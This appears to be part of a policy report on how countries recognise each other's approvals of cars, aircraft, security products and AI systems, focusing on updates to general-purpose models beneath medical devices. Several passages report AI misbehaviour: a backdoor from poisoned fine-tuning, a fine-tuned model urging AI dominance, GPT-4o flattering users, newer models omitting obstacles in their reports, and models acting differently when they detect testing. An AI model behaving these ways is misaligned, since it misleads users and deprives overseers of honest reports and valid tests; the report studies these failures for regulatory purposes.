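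These findings show a limit of comparing every version with a fixed baseline. The method works for a single number, such as a detection rate, but no single number captures the hundreds of ways an aircraft changes. Each change can pass its own test while the combination confuses a pilot. AI systems that are part of a larger product, or that run beside other software in a hospital, are closer to the aircraft than to the X-ray program. A periodic review of the whole product would catch problems in these systems that comparing scores does not.

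After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and EASA followed a day later. The FAA, the reference regulator for the design, waited until 13 March. EASA then announced that it would approve Boeing's changes itself instead of leaving this to the FAA, and review parts of the design beyond MCAS. The repaired MCAS software compares readings from two sensors, acts only once per event and leaves the pilot able to overpower it.

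The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. EASA and Canada followed in January 2021 and gave crews a way to silence a false stall warning, which the FAA's procedure lacked. Airlines in China did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. The validation agreement stayed in force throughout. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and told the FAA to press internationally for reviews of design changes to cover the whole aircraft.

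EASA could respond in this way because it had its own engineers and test pilots and issued its own certificate, which it could suspend. A regulator without either would have had to wait for the FAA.

### Security certificates for a single version

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The maker specifies what the product protects and against whom. A licensed laboratory then examines one version in one configuration, and a national certification body checks the work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from 2000, more than 30 countries accept these certificates, though only some of them issue their own.

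Evaluations have seven levels of depth. Countries originally accepted one another's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they cut general recognition to level 2, except for products tested against detailed requirements that several countries had written together. The members had found it hard to be sure that laboratories in different countries applied the deeper levels consistently, so they kept recognition where they could compare the laboratories' work.

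The procedure for updates is called assurance continuity. The maker compares the new version with the certified one and writes an impact analysis. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, such as a new menu layout, it adds the version to the product's public listing without a new evaluation. After a major change, such as a different method of checking passwords, the product goes back to a laboratory, which can reuse earlier results for the unchanged parts.

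A listing of this kind covers only the effect of the changes, not whether the product resists attacks discovered since the original evaluation. To test that, the maker can ask a laboratory to repeat the search for weaknesses on the unchanged product.

The procedure is too slow for security patches. Suppose a laboratory evaluates version 4.0 of a firewall, and two months later someone finds a security hole in it. The maker releases version 4.0.1 within days, but the certificate covers only 4.0. A ministry that must use certified products can keep the version with the known hole or install one without a certificate, and any sensible administrator would install the patch. If the maker releases a patch every month, it will have released 60 newer versions by the time a five-year certificate expires.

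Even a deep evaluation of a single version can miss flaws in that version. In 2017 researchers found that certified chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards, and fixed many of the cards with an online update. In 2024 another researcher found a different flaw in Infineon's chips that about 80 evaluations over 14 years had missed. Countries that recognised the chips' security certificates were therefore relying on evaluations that had missed the flaw.

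The EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, which has applied since February 2025, lets a maker have its patching procedure evaluated together with the product. The maker may then use that procedure for minor changes determined in advance and for critical vulnerabilities, among other cases. The provision for minor changes is similar to a change plan, but it covers security patches, which usually have a narrower purpose than retraining a model.

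### What each field recognises

The main differences concern what crosses the border and who finds out about a change.

| | Vehicles | Aircraft | Software security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What other countries accept | A type approval, plus an audit of the update process | The home authority's findings, as a basis for their own certificate | A certificate for one version |
| Who grades a change | The maker first, then the approving authority | The maker first, then the home authority | The maker first, then the certification body |
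| What other countries do about a change | Accept the approving authority's decision | Accept it or review it, depending on its importance | Recognise the new version once it is listed or certified again |
| How recognition failed | Emissions software that behaved differently in tests | A change that key assessors did not know about | Patched versions without certificates, and flaws in certified ones |

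Vehicle authorities come closest to recognising a manufacturer's update process, while security certifiers hold most strictly to the version they evaluated. Neither approach prevented failure. Process audits did not exist when Volkswagen wrote its emissions-cheating software, but they would probably not have exposed a manufacturer that set out to deceive. The version rule left buyers choosing between keeping the certified version and installing security fixes, because attackers could exploit flaws before the patched version was evaluated.

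Countries continued to trust each other's approvals when the receiving authority could still act on its own. European states can now test cars that another state approved, and EASA could refuse to follow the FAA. Trust suffered when the receiving authority learned of a change only from a party that had an interest in calling it small. For the X-ray program, the cheapest protections to copy would be the vehicle rules' readable software number and RDW's practice of informing every recognising country of an update. Being able to repeat a foreign assessment, as the aircraft authorities can, costs far more because it requires engineers who can find faults the maker has not mentioned. A small device regulator is unlikely to hire enough of them, but several regulators could share a team that examines the whole product every few years.

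## General-purpose models and products built on them

Regulators can name the version and purpose they assessed for a car, an aircraft or an X-ray program, but not for a general-purpose model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. One model may draft emails, write code, summarise medical notes and rank job applicants. The developer usually runs the model on its own servers and can replace it there, so a customer's product may start to behave differently even though the customer changed nothing. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in its first year.

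Many products also depend on the same few models. If 200 products ran on one model and each was approved in ten countries, one update to that model would change products covered by 2,000 approvals on the same day.

### No assessed version to compare with

The EU's AI Act regulates a model and a product built on it separately. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on someone else's model, the company is responsible for the agent and the model's developer is responsible for the model. The developer must document the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess and reduce its risks. But nobody carries out a conformity assessment of the model itself.

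Schnurr points out that the Act's test for a substantial modification doesn't fit general-purpose systems, because it compares a changed system with an assessed one, and these systems have no assessed version.

A product built on a general-purpose model can have a baseline. In one of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a chat system and builds a tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. By giving the system a high-risk purpose, the company becomes the provider and must assess the tool. The assessment covers the tool with the model it used at that time.

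It is harder to say whether a company becomes a provider of a high-risk system when it builds nothing and only gives its staff a general assistant. HR staff might still rank candidates by hand, but some might ask the assistant to compare applicants' skills and degrees. University teachers might use it to write sample solutions and then mark exams against them. A strict reading of the rules would turn thousands of employers into providers of high-risk systems because their staff summarise CVs, while a loose one would let an HR department rely heavily on a system that no one had assessed for recruitment. Schnurr wants the Commission's guidance to cover systems that gradually come to be used for high-risk work through staff habits, and agents that start such work without being instructed to.

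As a result, a foreign government often has no assessment of the model to recognise, though it can recognise the approval of a product built on it.

### The one-third threshold

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model under the AI Act if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, for example documenting the new training data. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for the most capable class of models and a third of 10^23 for the others.

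Under the guidelines, changes that the original developer makes to a model after the main training run are, by contrast, part of the same model's life, so they do not create a new model however much they alter its behaviour.

A rough calculation shows how high the threshold is. The computation needed to train a language model is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 operations. A third of that is 10^25. Now suppose a software company fine-tunes the model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, which is 3 million tokens. That takes 9 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

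A run of that size can change a model a great deal. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user was not told about. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave harmful advice or argued that AI should dominate humans in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did. The 20% figure applies to those selected questions and is not the rate in ordinary use.

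The content of the training data is not a reliable guide to a model's behavior. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data that had little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting data. A company could review each part of such a data set separately and reasonably approve both.

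Training can also pass the threshold without much effect on a particular use of the model. For example, training on a vast amount of text in a new language might pass one third but barely change the model's answers to English medical questions. A company can also change a product's behaviour without any training, by rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives.

The Commission chose the threshold to decide who must document a model, and computation has the advantage that a company can estimate it before modifying the model. A small firm that fine-tunes a model for recruitment must still meet the high-risk rules for its tool, however much computation it uses. Using the same threshold for mutual recognition would be a mistake, because a regulator that relied on a foreign approval and asked to hear only of modifications above one third would hear of almost none.

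### Documented changes between versions

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, its standard tests had looked good and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead with the update.

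A company that had built a symptom checker on that version could have had the same experience. Its tests would probably have measured whether the checker gave the right diagnosis, but not whether it gave in when a patient insisted on the wrong one.

Even a change that is trivial for a human reader can be serious for a product. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers to coding problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. Critics correctly objected that the result did not measure the quality of the code, but a product that passed the answers straight to another program would have stopped working.

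Developers now publish more about what changes in new models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

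This disclosure is useful, though awkward for product makers. A program that files medical records through the new model would behave better on average but would more often fail to mention a missing record. The instructions that reduce this problem are part of Codex, so any other product would need its own.

Product makers can protect themselves from model updates by calling a fixed, dated version of a model, where the developer offers one. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did not reach products that used a fixed version. But developers retire old versions, so a fixed version only postpones the change until a date the developer chooses.

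### A model swap beneath an approved product

Suppose the maker of the X-ray program adds a feature that uses a rented language model to write a two-line alert for the radiologist, and the FDA clears the program with that feature. A year later the model's developer retires the old model and sends all requests to its successor. The new alerts read better but more often omit which lung has collapsed.

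The law does not treat the developer as having made a new device. In Europe, the developer must keep up to date the documentation it gives to companies building on its model. According to Schnurr, the AI Act contains few rules on how companies in the chain should tell one another about modifications. A developer that serves thousands of customers over the internet may not know that one of them uses its model to write alerts about collapsed lungs.

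The maker must therefore work out whether the program now needs a new 510(k) submission in the United States or a fresh assessment in Europe, which it can do only if it knows about the swap. Device quality rules help a little. ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, which American rules have incorporated since February 2026, calls where applicable for a written agreement that suppliers announce changes in advance if these affect the buyer's specifications. A large hospital supplier might sign such an agreement for a cable, but a small company that rents a model on standard terms is in a weak position to ask for one, and the model's developer could hardly judge which changes affect the specifications of an X-ray alert. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model affects when a device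 refuses to answer and how it formats its output, yet the device maker can see little of that model.

| Party | Duty after the swap | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Updates its documentation | Its customers, if they look or have a contract |
| X-ray maker | Tests the program and decides whether it is a new product | The FDA, if the maker files |
| FDA | Reviews a new submission, if one arrives | Anyone who reads its public database |
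| TGA in Australia | None, because the register entry is unchanged | Possibly nobody |

Hospitals in Sydney would get the new model at the same time as hospitals in Boston. If the maker decided no American submission was necessary, or never noticed the swap, the TGA would have no routine way to find out about the change.

Changing the model in a recruitment tool leaves even fewer records. The vendor does its own conformity assessment, so it also decides whether that assessment still holds after the change. It must register the tool in an EU database, but the entry mostly describes the provider, the purpose and the general logic, and an official in Poland might not see that an Irish vendor had changed the model. Countries outside the EU have not recognised these assessments because no agreement covers the Act's requirements for such tools, so employers there rely on the vendor's word.

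Makers can limit the damage through design. The program could check the model's version before each request and fall back on a fixed sentence if that version has not passed the maker's tests. Or the maker could keep the medical decision away from the language model. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, describes such a device from UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the substance. Swapping the model in such a product can make the conversation worse but cannot change the protocol. The clearance also qualifies Mesko's count of no authorised generative devices.

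### Four linked systems in one hospital

An update to one product can also change how another behaves. In Schnurr's hospital, described earlier, a permitted update to system A, which scores surgical risk, disrupted the ward alarms of system C. C sets tight alarm thresholds for patients A rates as high-risk and loose ones for the rest, so that nurses do not face constant alarms. System B, which suggests anaesthetic doses, also depends on A, because it is more cautious with high-risk patients. System D depends on A indirectly, because it allocates beds partly using C's estimates.

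An invented example shows how this could harm patients. Of 1,000 elderly patients, the old version of A rated 300 as high-risk and the new version rates 200. The 100 patients no longer rated high-risk were at lower risk than the old version estimated, so A has improved. But they now get C's loose thresholds, which C's vendor validated on the patients the old version rated as low-risk. Those patients were healthier as a group than the ones the new version rates as low-risk. Suppose 15 of the 100 deteriorate after surgery. C might have caught 14 of them in time with tight thresholds, but catches 10 with loose ones. B has also been less cautious with these 100 patients, and D may have sent some of them to ordinary wards.

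All four approvals remain valid throughout, and so does any foreign approval that relies on them. A foreign regulator that had accepted each system separately would have accepted every part of an arrangement that no authority had looked at as a whole. Under the AI Act, a provider's monitoring should, where relevant, include analysis of interaction with other AI systems, but A's vendor may not know that C reads A's scores.

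Before switching to the new version of A, the hospital could run it on last month's patient data and feed the scores to a copy of C to see which alarms would have changed. This requires only stored data and some cooperation from C's vendor. But if all four products ran on the same general-purpose model, a single update could change them all at once, leaving the hospital no unchanged system to compare the others with.

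### What device regulators are considering

The FDA set out its thinking in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is concerned with the finished device, not the foundation model by itself. It would judge the device somewhat as hospitals judge a doctor, with broad standard tests followed by a check in realistic clinical conditions. The agency could then repeat the tests on a modified device and compare the scores. The original scores would give a product built on a general-purpose model the baseline that the model lacks.

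The paper distinguishes changes started by the maker from those started by the model's developer, and raises the question of how makers should detect the developer's changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for controlling changes run from a note in the maker's own quality files to FDA authorisation before release, with change plans in between. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A country relying on the FDA's clearance would inherit that uncertainty, but would get the monitoring only if someone did it locally.

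A model's developer could also describe the model to the FDA in a confidential file, which device makers could refer to in their submissions without seeing it. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with the way a maker of drug capsules can disclose its ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to its customers. The file could cover training data, known failures in health care and, most usefully for continuously updated systems, the developer's commitments to announce updates. Submitting the file would not mean the FDA had approved the model for any use.

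The scheme would be voluntary, and according to Innolitics the FDA mentions developers' "limited incentive to disclose". Health care is a small part of their business. Only the FDA would hold the file, so a regulator in Australia or Britain that relied on the clearance could not read it unless the developer agreed to share it. A developer that wanted its customers to sell abroad could fix this by naming other regulators when it files.

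RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments had come in by November and that commenters disagreed widely. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard called present device frameworks "ill equipped" for generative tools and proposed supervised practice and regular reassessment instead, modelled on the training of clinicians (Craven (2026) in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Google sells such models, so it has an interest in which rules replace the present ones, though the FDA's own paper makes the same comparison with clinicians.

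British findings raise similar concerns to the American questions. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, from July 2026, concludes that products built on language models can change significantly through the model's behaviour alone. It also warns that users tend to check outputs less closely once a device has proved accurate. Both findings weaken the common argument that rules can be relaxed because a professional will catch the errors. A radiologist who has read a year of correct X-ray alerts is less likely to notice that the new model has left out the side.

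FDA and MHRA officials discussed generative AI at the October conference. Beforehand, Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, argued that regulators must work closely because "these are global technologies". The MHRA's new strategy aims for a global standard for regulating medical technology and AI by 2030 (*UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026*). Neither agency appears to have offered to accept the other's tests of a generative device, and such an offer would be hard to make before either has settled on its tests.

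### Joint testing by government AI institutes

Governments cooperate more closely on the models themselves, but only on how to test them. In November 2024, public AI institutes from nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it took a more accurate name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. A second exercise covered ten languages and found that the models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A country that relies on tests run in English could therefore overestimate the safeguards in other languages.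 The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cyberattacks. The institutes said that they were mainly studying how to test agents, not the models' scores.

The US and UK AI safety institutes have jointly tested some models before release, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The developers took part voluntarily, and the tests did not count as market approval.

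No agreement appears to require any government to accept another government's evaluation of a general-purpose model. The government institutes that evaluate these models mostly have no power to approve or ban them, so they don't issue anything resembling a certificate.

The most developed proposal would avoid that obstacle by certifying countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests an international organisation that checks whether each country's regulation of AI meets agreed standards. Members would refuse imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries. The arrangement borrows from aviation, where an international body audits national authorities. It could cope with frequent updates because it assesses the regulator, not the model. But nobody has written the standards, and a government would have to let outsiders assess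 its regulator and accept a trade penalty if the regulator failed. Switzerland's experience with medical devices suggests that governments could easily use such a penalty in other disputes.

### Accepting test methods before test results

Agreeing on test methods is a smaller step than mutual recognition, and for general-purpose models it probably has to come first. A test result describes only one version of a model, which the next version may replace within months, while the same method can be used on many versions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also remains valid across versions, but it contains no measurement that two countries could compare.

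Suppose two institutes each give the same version of a model 500 tasks drawn from the same pool. One records a failure on 12% of them and the other on 18%. If both used the same method, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 500) ≈ 0.0225

or about 2.3 points. The gap of 6 points is more than two and a half times that, and chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 100 comparisons. The institutes almost certainly did something differently. Perhaps one allowed the model a second attempt, or used a stricter grader. Until they find the difference, neither can use the other's result, because a pass in one country might be a failure in the other.

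Once two laboratories get matching results on several versions of a model, they have a reason to trust each other's work on the next one. Five countries that each evaluate six releases a year carry out 30 evaluations, but they would need only six if they took turns and accepted each other's results. Each result would name the exact version evaluated and lapse when the developer replaces it.

The software security certifiers described earlier first promised to accept each other's results and later had to cut recognition back. Governments can avoid this with AI models by comparing laboratories before promising to accept their results.

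A shared testing method also has weaknesses. Once its tasks become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and scores rise without real improvement. Models may also detect that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, every country that shared the test would get misleading results. Those countries would also all miss any problem the test didn't cover. If five governments had adopted OpenAI's tests of April 2025, all five would have passed the flattering version of GPT-4o.

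Countries could reduce these risks by sharing the procedure and keeping some tasks private. Each institute would run the common tasks plus a set of its own, in its own languages and on the matters that concern it most. A large gap between common and private scores would suggest that a developer had trained on the common tasks or that those tasks left something out. Private tasks cost money to write, but each country would need far fewer of them than for a full evaluation of its own.

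Even good shared tests of a model cannot replace tests of the products built on it. A language model that invents facts less often may still fail to state which lung has collapsed. If a joint test by the institutes showed that a new version of a model gave longer answers, refused more requests or followed instructions less closely, device regulators could ask every manufacturer that uses the model to rerun its own tests before switching. To do this, regulators would need a list of which approved products use which model, but device registers do not normally record this.
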